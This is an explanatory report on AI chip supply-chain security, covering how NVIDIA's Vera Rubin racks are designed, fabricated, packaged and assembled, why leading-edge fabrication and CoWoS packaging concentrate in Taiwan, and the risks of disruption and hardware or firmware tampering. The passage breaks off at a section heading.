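# AI chip supply-chain security: production concentrated in Taiwan and tampering with hardware and firmware

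## How an AI chip is made and where it can be stopped or altered

AI chip supply-chain security deals with two risks to the processors that train and run advanced AI. The factories that make them may stop delivering, or somebody may alter a chip or the software stored on it before it reaches a data centre. Both risks arise because companies that sell AI chips mostly design them and pay other companies, many of them in Taiwan, to make them. NVIDIA, the best-known designer of AI accelerators (processors built for the arithmetic of AI models), describes its supply chain in its *2026 Annual Report* (2026) as "mainly concentrated in Asia".

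This section uses NVIDIA's current product, the Vera Rubin NVL72, as its example. It is a rack, a cabinet about the size of a large refrigerator, that holds 72 Rubin GPUs (the accelerators) and 36 Vera CPUs (general-purpose processors). NVIDIA announced in November 2026 that volume shipments had begun in the third quarter. By early December, shipments had passed 1,000 racks a month, or about 72,000 GPUs, according to the Korean journalist 박 (2026) in *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*.

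### From design to data centre

NVIDIA had about 42,000 employees in 38 countries at the end of its 2026 fiscal year, 31,000 of them in research and development, so a design can pass through many countries before it reaches a factory. Engineers describe the circuit in code, and design software translates the code into logic gates and the connections between them. NVIDIA names two American companies, Synopsys and Cadence, and a German one, Siemens, as partners in this kind of software.

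Chip designers buy some ready-made circuit blocks, such as memory controllers, from specialist firms, which is cheaper than designing them from scratch. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), treats fitting these blocks together as a separate stage, called integration. NVIDIA also licenses technology from third parties.

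What comes out at the end is a layout file, which gives the shape and position of every transistor and wire on the chip. The usual format is GDS II, as Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, explain, and the designer sends the file to a foundry, a company that manufactures other companies' designs. For Vera Rubin the foundry is Taiwan's TSMC, the largest in the world. (Samsung also makes wafers for NVIDIA.)

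The foundry or a specialist mask shop turns the layout into a set of masks, which are plates that each carry the pattern of one layer of the chip. Before the masks are made, TSMC uses software from NVIDIA to compute how to distort the pattern so that it will print correctly. The pattern on a mask therefore differs from the layout file even when nobody has tampered with it.

In the factory, machines project each pattern onto a wafer, a disc of silicon that holds many copies of the chip, and build up the circuit layer by layer. A node is one generation of this manufacturing process, and names such as "3 nanometres" no longer measure any particular part of the chip. TSMC makes Vera Rubin's chips on its 5-nanometre and 3-nanometre nodes. Very few companies can match these nodes because the plants cost so much.

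High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is made of stacked memory chips. NVIDIA buys memory from two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and from Micron, an American one. Each Rubin GPU needs eight HBM stacks, so a rack needs 576, and a month's output at the December rate needs 576,000. In June 2026 NVIDIA (2026) announced a multiyear partnership with SK Hynix to develop later generations of memory and expand supply.

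Packaging joins the processor and its memory in one protective unit and connects them to outside circuits. TSMC's method, CoWoS, mounts them side by side on a shared wiring layer, which sits on a substrate, essentially a very fine circuit board. Kinsus makes substrates for NVIDIA in Taoyuan, Taiwan, and Samsung Electro-Mechanics makes them in Sejong and Busan, South Korea. Outsourced assemblers, which package and test chips for other companies, do part of the packaging. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Expands Commitments With Supply Chain Partners to Support AI Infrastructure Buildout* describes new production lines at one of them, SPIL in Taiwan, that will make the wiring layers and also assemble and test chips. Another, the American company Amkor, is expanding in Arizona and South Korea with funding from NVIDIA.

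Testers then run signals through each chip and compare the results with the specification. KYEC, also in Taiwan, is one of the companies that do this for NVIDIA. After testing, somebody loads data into the chip, including secret keys that it will later need to prove its identity or decrypt information. NIST calls this step provisioning.

The finished package goes onto a circuit board, and the board into a server. TVBS News reported that the Vera Rubin platform has seven core types of chip, including data processing units and networking parts as well as GPUs. The contract manufacturers that assemble the servers include Foxconn (the trading name of Hon Hai), Quanta, Wistron, Pegatron and Inventec. All are Taiwanese, though Foxconn also has plants in North America and Europe. More than a million rack components for Vera Rubin come together in Taiwan, from 25 factory sites. NVIDIA (2026) put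 the worldwide total at more than 350 factories in 30 countries, with 150 partner companies in Taiwan alone.

Servers also need firmware, the low-level software stored on a device that starts and controls its hardware. The GPU, the network cards and the baseboard management controller (BMC) each have their own. The BMC is a small separate computer on the server board that lets an administrator manage the machine remotely, even when the server is off. Chip designers, component makers and server makers each write some of this firmware, and the owner changes much of it after delivery by installing updates.

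The last steps, shipping and installation, are getting shorter. NVIDIA and Foxconn plan to deliver seven racks in one container with servers and cooling already installed, which NVIDIA expects to cut installation at a prepared site from about six months to as little as 14 days. Fewer people would then handle the hardware at the data centre, and security would depend more on what happened at the assembly plant. Shipping routes can also become longer for political reasons. Under a US licence of February 2026, NVIDIA's older H200 accelerators must pass an inspection in the United States before they go to customers in China.

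No single company can see this whole chain, according to a talk by Daniel O'Loughlin of the chip designer Qualcomm, reported by the industry's trade association, SEMI (2026). He listed design teams, software suppliers, mask shops, foundries, assemblers and distributors as places where an attacker or a careless supplier could compromise a device.

### Three kinds of harm

Security engineers classify harms by what the victim loses, and a loss of availability means that the product does not arrive. Chip buyers experienced this in the 2021 shortage, and NVIDIA has had lead times of more than 12 months for some supplies. A stoppage can also begin at suppliers other than TSMC, because a rack missing any one component can't be sold. NVIDIA warns investors of this risk in its annual report, and its spending reflects the same concern. *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to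 reserve production capacity* (Uko, 2026) describes billion-dollar deals with six suppliers of substrates, packaging, testing and optical parts, with the extra capacity due in 2027 and 2028.

Loss of integrity means that the product arrives but somebody has changed it. *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (2026) describes a proposed attack of this kind, not an incident from the field. One company designs an accelerator and runs the final tests itself, but a foundry or the seller of a bought-in circuit block secretly alters the circuit before fabrication. The change makes the units that multiply and add numbers, the basic operation of AI, wear out early. The new chip still passes the designer's tests, and errors appear later, when the customer is running a model on it.

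Loss of confidentiality means theft of secrets. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) cites the Hermes attack, in which a person with physical access to a GPU reads the unencrypted traffic between it and the rest of the computer and reconstructs the entire neural network. Thieves can also target the layout file through a badly secured vendor or a compromised workstation.

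The focus here is on availability and integrity. Theft is included only where it bears on one of them or is carried out using an altered chip. The categories overlap in practice. Dorschel and colleagues point out that a malicious circuit could leak secrets or shut a machine down as well as corrupt its results.

### What an attacker could change at each step

For integrity, two properties of a step matter most: how many units one change reaches, and whether the owner can reverse it.

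| Step | What an attacker could change | How many units it reaches | Can the owner undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design, design software, bought-in blocks | The circuit's logic | Every chip of that design; a shared block also reaches other companies' chips | No; a redesign helps only later chips |
| Layout file and masks | The pattern that the foundry prints | Every chip printed from that file or mask | No; a new mask helps only later chips |
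| Wafer fabrication | Process settings, on all wafers or a few | One batch up to the whole output | No |
| Memory stacks | The memory's own circuits | Every package with an affected stack | Only by replacing the package |
| Packaging | Wiring, or an extra or substituted chip | Usually a batch | Only by replacing the package |
| Test and key loading | Test results; the keys | Every chip through that station | Sometimes; some keys are permanent |
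| Circuit board | Added or substituted components | One batch, or every board of a design | Yes, by replacing the board |
| Server assembly | Parts inside the machine | Often one customer's order | Yes, by replacing the part |
| Firmware loading and updates | Code on the GPU, network card or BMC | One server, or every device that takes the update | Often, by reinstalling; not code in read-only memory |
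| Shipping and installation | Parts or firmware | One shipment or site | Usually, once found |

Interference at the stages in the top rows has the widest reach and is the hardest to reverse, and it does not always require control of a factory. *Can SOLARBURST go silicon?* (2026) demonstrates, on an open-source design flow, that compromised design tools and software dependencies can affect design files and later stages. Dorschel and colleagues consider an outsider who intercepts the layout file on its way to the foundry, and a single foundry employee with access to it. Either could swap one standard circuit element for another, and normal production would then copy the change onto every chip.

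An attack that reaches more customers is also more likely to be discovered, though. A change to a mask reaches every customer, and one of them may cut a chip open and inspect it. Altering a server on its way to a chosen buyer exposes the change to far fewer people. An attacker targeting one laboratory may well prefer the later stages, at the bottom of the table.

According to Rekhi and colleagues, an attacker can add a hardware Trojan (a malicious change to the chip's circuit, often dormant until some rare event) only during design, integration or manufacturing, before the chip is packaged. Provisioning and delivery come too late. They still count testing as critical, because a dishonest or compromised test house could approve altered chips.

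Tampering with firmware can be much easier to undo than tampering with silicon. Installing clean firmware on a server may take minutes, although code in boot ROM, the read-only memory from which a chip starts, cannot be replaced. If the silicon itself has been altered, the owner has to replace the chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) puts the cost of 4 million H100s, an earlier NVIDIA accelerator, at $120 billion, or $30,000 each. Factories would also have to be able to supply 4 million new chips, so recovering from tampering depends on chip availability.

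In August 2026 the US National Security Agency published a catalogue of threats to custom chips, which sorts an adversary's possible compromises into 18 categories, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development*. The catalogue covers the process from design requirements to delivery. But the accompanying guidance mainly addresses packages that contain a single chip and leaves out firmware, according to a summary by the chip-technology company Rambus. A Rubin GPU shares its package with eight memory stacks and needs firmware to start, so much of what could go wrong with it falls outside the guidance.

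### Where people disagree

People who work on these risks disagree about which is greater. Shortages and long lead times are documented, and Taiwan's vulnerable location is well known. Concern about altered chips rests more on what researchers have shown to be possible. Those who hold it correctly point out that a well-made Trojan would leave no record, but this also makes their claim hard to test.

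A second dispute is whether to move production to other countries or verify what the present factories make. New factories elsewhere would reduce the effects of a stoppage in Taiwan, but whether they would make tampering less likely depends on who the tamperer is. *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (2019) reported that the US government had identified the untrusted foundry as the supply chain's most significant weakness. Rekhi and colleagues rank the danger differently. On their ten-point scale for Trojan insertion, a conspiracy of everyone involved scores 10. Without the manufacturer it scores 8, and without the designer only 6, since designers know the circuit well enough to hide a trigger in it. The scale is relative and illustrative, but if the ranking is right, moving production to a factory in Arizona would leave the larger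 part of the Trojan problem unsolved. In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2026), Ilhan, Withers and colleagues argue for verification, with neutral third parties as inspectors and the strictest checks on the most critical chips, but they concede that no single technique gives enough protection.

Either silicon or firmware could be the weaker point. Changes to silicon are permanent and may be very hard to find, but an attacker has to make them before the chip is packaged. Many more people can alter firmware, and they can do it at any time in the machine's life, but the owner can usually replace it if they notice the change.

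## Why leading-edge fabrication is concentrated in Taiwan

TSMC makes the processors in the Vera Rubin rack on leading-edge nodes, the newest ones, currently those named about 5 nanometres and below. Samsung and Intel also make chips on such nodes, but TSMC makes far more of them, and nearly all of its leading-edge factories are in Taiwan. The price of a factory partly explains TSMC's lead, but Samsung and Intel could also afford to build them, so price alone doesn't explain why they fell behind.

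### How large Taiwan's share is

The most often repeated estimate is that Taiwan has 92% of the world's leading-edge capacity. Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, a US trade body, published it in 2021 using 2019 data. It covers factory capacity for logic chips below 10 nanometres and gives South Korea the other 8%. In 2024 the same organisations replaced it with an estimate for 2022, which gives Taiwan 69% and South Korea 31%. Both estimates measure capacity rather than output, so a production line running at half capacity counts the same as a full one. The "below 10 nanometres" category also now includes 7-nanometre chips, which are no longer leading-edge.

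TSMC's sales are a more current guide. In the third quarter of 2026, 2-nanometre chips brought in 8% of its wafer revenue, 3-nanometre chips 33% and 5-nanometre chips 28%, according to *台積電財報》Q3稅後純益達7,630億、EPS 29.43元 2奈米營收占比來到8%* (黃, 2026). Together, these leading-edge nodes made up 69% of wafer revenue, or roughly $30 billion.

For now, all the 3-nanometre and 2-nanometre wafers come from Taiwan. TSMC's first Arizona factory makes 4-nanometre chips, according to *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026). TSMC counts those chips in its 5-nanometre generation. Even if Arizona made a quarter of that generation, Taiwan would still account for about 90% of TSMC's leading-edge revenue.

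TrendForce, a Taiwanese market-research firm, estimated that TSMC earned about 71% of all foundry revenue in the third quarter of 2025, with Samsung second at about 7%. TSMC's share of leading-edge foundry revenue must be higher, because several of the other large foundries make no leading-edge chips.

Most of the important AI accelerators depend on these wafers. NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs and AMD's Instinct MI300 series use the 5-nanometre generation, according to heise's *TSMC achieves record revenue and doesn't believe in a bursting AI bubble*, and NVIDIA's newer Rubin uses 3 nanometres. TSMC also makes Google's TPUs, Microsoft's and Meta's accelerators, and those designed by Amazon's subsidiary Annapurna. The main exception is Huawei, whose Ascend accelerators come from SMIC, a foundry in mainland China that works on older nodes.

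### What a factory costs

On the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC's managers said the company planned to spend $60 billion to $64 billion on factories and equipment in 2026, 70% to 80% of it on advanced processes. They also announced another $100 billion for Arizona, which C.C. Wei, the chairman and chief executive, said would probably pay for four or more fabs (chip factories), including packaging plants. That works out at up to $25 billion each.

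Much of the cost of a leading-edge fab is in its tools. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which cost well over $100 million each, and a large fab needs many of them. The owner has to pay for the tools even when they are idle. A hypothetical fab that costs $20 billion, lasts five years and can process 30,000 wafers a month would cost about $11,000 per wafer at full capacity and $22,000 at half capacity, excluding materials, power and staff.

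The owner must also commit the money long before orders arrive. Wei said that for A14, the node that will follow 2 nanometres, it would take five to seven years to develop the process, build the capacity and reach high volume. A company that misjudges demand may build a fab it has no orders for, or have no fab ready when customers need it.

TSMC can pay for its capital investment out of its own business. In the second quarter of 2026, it took in NT$783 billion in cash from operations, more than the NT$496 billion it spent on capital investment. Intel has relied partly on US government support, and Samsung can draw on its profits from memory chips.

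### Pooling many designers' orders

Very few chip designers sell enough chips to fill a leading-edge fab. In the 1980s most chip companies nevertheless ran their own factories, and those with spare capacity sold it to smaller firms, often their competitors.

Morris Chang, who had spent 25 years at the American chipmaker Texas Instruments, founded TSMC in 1987 to make only chips designed by other companies. Taiwan's government put up about half the money and the Dutch electronics company Philips more than a quarter. The first process technology came from a Taiwanese state research institute, which had learned chipmaking under licence from the American company RCA. TSMC started well behind the leading chipmakers, but it had no chips of its own to sell, so customers could show it their designs without helping a competitor.

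This arrangement let companies such as NVIDIA, founded in 1993, start without a factory. It also spread the risk of an empty fab over many products. In the second quarter of 2026, for example, TSMC's smartphone revenue fell 4% while its revenue from high-performance computing, which includes AI, rose 20%. TSMC can move some capacity between its 7-, 5- and 3-nanometre nodes, and it has been converting 5-nanometre tools in Taiwan to make 3-nanometre wafers.

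A foundry with this many customers can also judge demand better than any one of them can. Wei said in July that he believed each customer's account of its needs, but that "all the truth together is not a truth", because they all forecast very aggressively. TSMC therefore checks how far its customers' customers have got with their data centres before it builds more capacity.

### Yield, and learning from volume

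A die is the piece of a wafer that becomes one chip, and yield is the share of dies that work. In the simplest model, defects fall on the wafer at random and any one of them ruins the die it lands on. The number of defects on a die then follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance that a die has none is

Y = exp(−A × D)

where A is the area of the die in square centimetres and D is the average number of defects per square centimetre. Large AI accelerators use dies of around 8 square centimetres, close to the most that a standard lithography machine can print in one exposure. A phone processor is nearer to 1. A standard wafer, 30 centimetres across, has room for about 65 of the large dies. The values below are illustrative, including a price of $20,000 per wafer.

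| Defects per cm² (D) | Yield, 1 cm² die | Yield, 8 cm² die | Good 8 cm² dies per wafer | Wafer cost per good 8 cm² die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 82% | 20% | 13 | about $1,500 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 45% | 29 | about $700 |

Halving the defects on a wafer increases the number of working phone chips by about a tenth, but more than doubles the number of working large accelerators. A foundry's lead in yield is therefore worth much more to AI companies than to most other customers.

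Engineers reduce D by tracing defects to their sources, such as a machine that sheds particles or a polishing step that scratches one wafer in a thousand. Higher volume helps because a fault that rare is much easier to find in a hundred thousand wafers than in a few hundred. Suppose, again only for illustration, that D falls by 20% each time a company doubles the total number of wafers it has processed. A company with eight times its rival's total is three doublings ahead, so its D is about half the rival's (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51). If the rival's D is 0.2, the leader's is about 0.1, and the leader gets 45% good dies instead of 20%.

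The leader can then charge less per working chip, or charge the same and invest the difference in its next fab. Either way, designers have a reason to choose it, and their orders give it more wafers to process, so it learns even faster.

Each new node partly resets this process because new nodes start with many defects. At D = 0.5, an 8 square centimetre die would yield about 2%, but a 1 square centimetre die would still yield 61%. So it makes sense for phone chips to move to a new node first and for large accelerators to follow once defects have fallen. This was the pattern in 2026, when Apple and other phone-chip designers were moving to 2 nanometres while NVIDIA's new GPU used 3. The early wafers are still expensive. TSMC expected the start of 2-nanometre production to reduce its gross margin by three to four percentage points in the second half of the year.

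The formula exaggerates the penalty for large dies. Real defects tend to cluster, so more dies have none, and designers include spare circuits. NVIDIA's H100 has 144 processing blocks on the die, but the main version uses only 132, so a chip with a few bad blocks can still be sold. The leader still has an advantage, but it is probably smaller than the table suggests.

### Why the factories are in Taiwan

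Cost, pooled orders and learning explain why one company might end up with most of the market, but not why its factories would all be in one place. TSMC started in Hsinchu, beside the research institute that supplied its first technology, and later built large sites in Taichung, Tainan and Kaohsiung. All four places are on the island's west coast, within a few hours of each other by train. Engineers who have solved a problem in one fab can be at another the same day, and equipment makers can keep specialists and spare parts near many customers' machines. Many of the companies that test chips, make substrates and assemble servers are also in Taiwan.

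The value of this clustering is hard to estimate. TSMC expects its overseas fabs to reduce its gross margin by two to three percentage points in their early years and by three to four later on. Those reductions also reflect foreign wages, construction costs and the small initial scale of new sites, so only part of them comes from leaving the cluster. TSMC's building plans may be better evidence of where it prefers to build. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), an account of the company's October earnings call, reports that TSMC intends to build 13 leading-edge and packaging plants in Taiwan and five or six abroad over the next few years.

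### How rivals fell behind

Around 2000, about twenty companies could make chips on the newest node. Most stopped trying to keep up as costs rose. GlobalFoundries, an American foundry, stopped work on its 7-nanometre process in 2018, which left TSMC, Samsung and Intel.

Intel had been ahead of both for decades. It planned to start its 10-nanometre process around 2016 but reached volume production only in 2019. Its engineers had tried to shrink the circuits unusually far in one step, without EUV machines, which were not ready. In 2020 Intel said that yields on its next process were about a year behind plan. TSMC had meanwhile shrunk its circuits in smaller steps, and had Apple's phone chips to fill its new fabs from 2014. By 2024 Intel was buying leading-edge chips from TSMC for some of its main PC processors. Intel's 18A process, which it hopes will win back customers, went into production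 in Arizona in 2025.

Samsung ran into trouble later. It began 3-nanometre production in June 2022, some months before TSMC, using a new type of transistor that TSMC put off until 2 nanometres. Reports of poor yields followed. That year, Qualcomm moved its best phone processor from Samsung to TSMC, and NVIDIA moved its gaming GPUs.

Production volume alone does not explain this history. In the early 2010s Intel made more leading-edge wafers than TSMC, yet it fell behind. Learning from high volume helps a leader stay ahead, but it can still lose its lead by choosing a process badly, and this could happen to TSMC too. Perhaps for that reason, TSMC is cautious about new tools. It plans to adopt High-NA EUV, the latest generation of lithography, only in 2030, after some competitors. Wei told analysts in October that by then the technology would be mature and cheap enough for volume production.

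Customers can't switch foundries quickly even when a rival improves. A designer has to fit each chip to one foundry's process and make test chips, and the foundry has to prepare capacity. Wei said the whole process takes about five years, though he has an interest in saying so. Terafab, Elon Musk's plan for a large new chip factory, offers some support for Wei's view. 张 reports that Musk's side has been discussing a partnership with TSMC, and Wei insists that TSMC would have to run any factory they share.

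### Supply at 3 and 2 nanometres in late 2026

By the second quarter of 2026 TSMC could process 160,000 to 175,000 3-nanometre wafers a month. This was still too few for its customers, according to TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15%* (2026), which expected prices to rise 15% in the second half of the year. In July an analyst suggested to Wei that demand at 3 nanometres and below was 30% to 50% above what TSMC could supply. Wei gave no number but called the difference "a very big gap". In October the company said it expected supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*.

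NVIDIA and Apple dominate TSMC's advanced capacity, according to unnamed supply-chain sources cited in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026). The same sources say that Amazon's Annapurna recently obtained more capacity at 3 nanometres. The exact split among customers is not public.

Even Apple ran short of leading-edge capacity for its own chips, which it said was its main supply problem in the quarter to 26 September (Chen, 2026, *Apple says 2nm transition is easing its advanced-node chip constraints*). Other phone-chip designers also moved to 2 nanometres in 2026, mainly to avoid the crowded 3-nanometre lines, according to Liu (2026) in *Cloud AI squeezes 2nm capacity, pressuring mobile SoCs*. Their move has helped to fill the 2-nanometre lines too, and the shortage there may force them to keep some top models on older nodes through 2027 (Liu, 2026, *2nm capacity crunch may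 keep smartphone SoC makers on split-node strategy*).

TSMC is adding capacity more slowly than demand is growing. In October it raised its forecast for 2026 sales growth to 44% but left its capital budget unchanged (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, 2026). An extra 3-nanometre fab in Tainan should start volume production in the first half of 2028. Until then, buyers who can't get enough from TSMC have to wait or turn to other foundries, as some already have (Chen, *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain*, 2026). If a TSMC fab stopped, the company would have very little spare capacity to make up the lost output.

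### Narrow points outside Taiwan

TSMC depends on a few suppliers. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV lithography machines, so no company can build a competitive leading-edge fab without it. In July TSMC's managers said they foresaw no bottlenecks in their expansion plans, but by October they described the supply of chipmaking equipment as tight. On 4 December, at a ground-breaking ceremony in Arizona, Wei told customers that he had no wafers to spare and joked that they should ask ASML and the American toolmakers Applied Materials and Lam Research, according to 三立新聞網's *沒多餘晶圓了！魏哲家點名3大設備商高層「台積電晶圓不夠去找他們要」* (2026).

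High-bandwidth memory is another bottleneck, since SK Hynix and Samsung make most of theirs in South Korea. Packaging is a third, and much of it is also done in Taiwan. A new logic fab in another country would still need Dutch lithography machines, and its chips would still need South Korean memory.

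## Why advanced packaging is concentrated as well

Most of the packaging that joins compute dies to memory also takes place in Taiwan, again mainly at TSMC. Few people expected packaging to become a bottleneck. Nenni (2023), in *TSMC 2023 North America Technology Symposium Overview Part 3*, remembers "a collective sigh" in the industry when TSMC announced CoWoS, because packaging earned comparatively low margins. The first CoWoS product, in 2012, was a Xilinx chip with four identical slices side by side. In July 2026, Wei told analysts on TSMC's earnings call that packaging capacity was so tight that "now it limits my customers' growth".

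### Why accelerators need it

One exposure through a mask, also called a reticle, covers at most 26 by 33 millimetres, which normally limits a die to about 860 square millimetres. A processor with more logic than fits on one die needs several dies, connected very closely. NVIDIA's Rubin has two large compute dies for this reason.

Memory is the other reason. Each HBM stack in a Rubin package has 2,048 data connections. If the wires lay side by side in a single layer, with 4 micrometres from one wire to the next, they would take up about 8 millimetres, less than the width of the stack. Every version of CoWoS can achieve this. At 25 micrometres, roughly what an ordinary substrate allows, they would take up 51 millimetres. Real packages use several layers and need extra wires for power and shielding, but ordinary substrates are still far too coarse. Longer wires also use more energy per bit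 and distort fast signals, so designers place the memory within a few millimetres of the logic. AnandTech (2020) also described bandwidth and power efficiency as limits of organic substrates.

### From loose dies to a tested package

CoWoS stands for "chip on wafer on substrate", which is also the order of assembly. The original version works like this, with the middle steps in the order that WikiChip's *Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate (CoWoS)* gives:

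1. A foundry makes interposers, many to a wafer. An interposer is a slab of silicon with fine wiring on top and usually no transistors. Copper-filled holes run part of the way down through it.
2. Testers check the compute dies before anybody cuts them from their own wafer, and memory makers test their stacks, so that only parts that seem good go further.
3. Machines place the dies and memory stacks on the interposer wafer and bond them through micro-bumps, which are tiny solder contacts. Resin then fills the gaps.
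4. Machines grind down the back of the wafer until the copper in the holes is exposed, add larger solder bumps there, and cut the wafer into units.
5. An assembler solders each unit to a substrate, which spreads the connections out far enough for a circuit board to use them.
6. Testers run the complete package. Some faults appear only now, after all the parts are in place.

Silicon, resin and substrate expand by different amounts when heated, so a package can warp and crack its own joints. Larger packages are harder to keep flat. Buying the same part from several suppliers protects a buyer against a stoppage. But it also makes warping worse, according to Jun He, TSMC's head of packaging, in TrendForce's *TSMC’s 5.5-Reticle CoWoS Reportedly Tops 99% Yield* (2026). Each supplier's parts have slightly different thermal and mechanical properties, and TSMC has to adjust for them.

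### CoWoS variants and Intel's EMIB

The original method, now sold as CoWoS-S, places all the chips on one silicon interposer. TSMC's *CoWoS* gives the interposer's maximum size as 3.3 reticles, or about 2,700 square millimetres. A foundry has to stitch together several exposures to make an interposer that large, and its size makes a defect likely.

CoWoS-R, in volume production since 2023, replaces the silicon with layers of polymer and copper, which are cheaper and more flexible but have coarser wiring. According to SemiWiki, the spacing is about 4 micrometres in CoWoS-R and less than 1 in CoWoS-S. CoWoS-L, in volume production since 2024, also uses mostly polymer and copper, but it adds small silicon bridges only where neighbouring dies need very dense wiring. Small bridges are much easier to make without defects than one big slab, so CoWoS-L can be made larger. TSMC (2026) said in April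 that it was producing packages of 5.5 reticles.

Intel's EMIB (Embedded Multi-die Interconnect Bridge) also uses small silicon bridges, but embeds them in the substrate and has no interposer. A newer version, EMIB-T, adds vertical connections through the bridges to help deliver power. Leaving out the interposer eliminates a large component but places greater demands on the substrate.

Intel says EMIB-T can already support packages of more than 6 reticles and will support more than 12 by 2028. 张 reports that Wei told analysts in October he thought no other company was yet producing even 5-reticle packages in volume. Both statements can be true, because a technology can support packages that no company yet produces in volume.

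### What one bad part costs

If each part goes into the package successfully with probability p, and failures are independent, the share of good packages with n parts is

Y = pⁿ

A Rubin package has two compute dies and eight memory stacks, so n is 10 if we ignore smaller pieces. TSMC's 14-reticle package, planned for 2028, will hold about ten compute dies and 20 memory stacks, so n is about 30.

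| Success per part | Good packages, 10 parts | Good packages, 30 parts |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 74% |
| 99.8% | 98% | 94% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% |

An assembler usually can't remove a part once the resin has set, so a single bad joint can waste everything else in the package. If each package holds two compute dies and eight memory stacks, a batch of 1,000 packages with a 90% assembly yield loses 200 dies and 800 stacks, most of them in working order. At a 98% yield, the losses fall to 40 dies and 160 stacks.

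TSMC vice president Yuan Li-pen said in May 2026 that the yield of 5.5-reticle CoWoS had passed 98% (Chang and Chao, 2026, *TSMC touts advanced packaging, 2nm progress at tech symposium*). In August, TSMC said the yield was consistently above 98% on several customers' products and had reached 99% on some. Press reports put EMIB-T at about 90%. For a ten-part package, a 98% yield means that about one part in 500 fails, and a 90% yield means about one in 100. This comparison is rough. TSMC's figure is self-reported and may not count packages that fail because a memory stack arrived faulty. The two processes may also be making packages of different sizes, and EMIB-T is newer.

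Even so, a customer with scarce and expensive parts has good reason to prefer the more experienced packager, and that packager's advantage grows with the number of parts. He also said that TSMC had cut the time to develop a new generation of CoWoS from about two years to one, so a rival has to improve quickly just to avoid falling further behind.

Wafers are light and travel easily by air, so the need to trace faults explains better than freight costs why the packager should be near the fab. When a package fails, engineers have to work out whether the die, the memory, the interposer or the bonding caused the failure, and the foundry holds the records of how it made the die. If one company does both the fabrication and the packaging, its engineers can compare data from the two directly, and the customer has one supplier to hold responsible.

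Capital is less of a barrier to packaging than to building fabs. TSMC set aside 10% to 20% of its 2026 capital budget, or roughly $6 billion to $13 billion, for packaging, testing, mask-making and some smaller items together. Wei plays down the link between packaging and wafer production. When an analyst asked whether packaging could give Intel a way into TSMC's wafer business, he answered that in that case ASE, the largest outsourced assembler, would be a foundry competitor too. This is a fair argument that packaging skill doesn't make a company a foundry, but a foundry could still gain from doing its own packaging.

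### How much capacity there is

TSMC does not publish its CoWoS capacity in wafers. In October 2025 its managers declined to give figures for their 2026 plan, according to a call summary by VectorShift. The widely repeated figures come from equipment makers, investors and the trade press.

| Period | CoWoS wafers a month at TSMC | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | A little over 30,000 | Equipment makers' estimate |
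| 2025 | 70,000 | Equipment makers' estimate |
| End of 2026 | More than 130,000 | Equipment makers' estimate; investors say 120,000 to 140,000 |
| 2027 | At least 200,000 | Equipment makers' estimate of TSMC's target |
| End of 2027 | 240,000 to 260,000 | Optimistic market forecast |
| 2028 | 260,000 | Press report of TSMC's plan |

The equipment makers' figures and the optimistic forecast for 2027 appeared in the Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES on 10 July 2026, and 东方财富网's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026) reprinted them. Chen's *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026), in the paper's English edition, called the 200,000 figure "market chatter". The investors' range comes from TrendForce (2026), which took it from a Taiwanese newspaper. The 2028 figure has the weakest support because it comes from AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC’s CoWoS Shortage* (2026), an AI-drafted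 summary of an article by the Taiwanese outlet TechNews.

TSMC does publish a growth rate, which allows a rough check. It expects CoWoS capacity to grow by more than 80% a year from 2022 to 2027, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Sees AI Wafer Demand Rising 11x From 2022–2026*. Three years of 80% growth from 30,000 in 2024 gives 175,000 in 2027, and "more than 80%" from "a little over 30,000" could easily give 200,000. To reach 260,000 by the end of 2027, TSMC would have to double its capacity in one year. That is possible, since He says capacity has nearly doubled in each of the past three years. Past forecasts have also been too low, such as the 90,000 expected for the end of 2026 in TrendForce's *TSMC Ramps up CoWoS Capacity across Taiwan* (2024).

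The number of packages is growing more slowly than the number of wafers, though, because interposers are getting larger. By area alone, a standard wafer has room for at most 26 interposers of 3.3 reticles, 15 of 5.5 reticles or 6 of 14 reticles, and fewer fit in practice because the wafer is round. If TSMC doubled its wafers while the typical package grew from 3.3 to 5.5 reticles, it would make only about 20% more packages, although each would contain more silicon. TSMC is developing a version that uses rectangular panels, partly to offset this drop in packages per wafer.

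People close to TSMC disagree about how short CoWoS supply still is. In June investors estimated that supply was about 20% short of demand and expected the gap to narrow to 10% by year-end. In July Wei said the shortage was limiting customers, and in August He said TSMC was "getting very close" to meeting demand. Supply-chain sources told Chen in September that CoWoS was still tight. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* also suggests a shortage, since a supplier with spare capacity would have trouble raising prices that much.

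Packaging capacity can grow faster than fab capacity. Equipment makers say packaging tools take seven to nine months from order to delivery, so TSMC can add packaging lines in about a year if a building is ready. The extra 3-nanometre fab in Tainan won't start volume production until 2028.

### Who gets the capacity, and where it is

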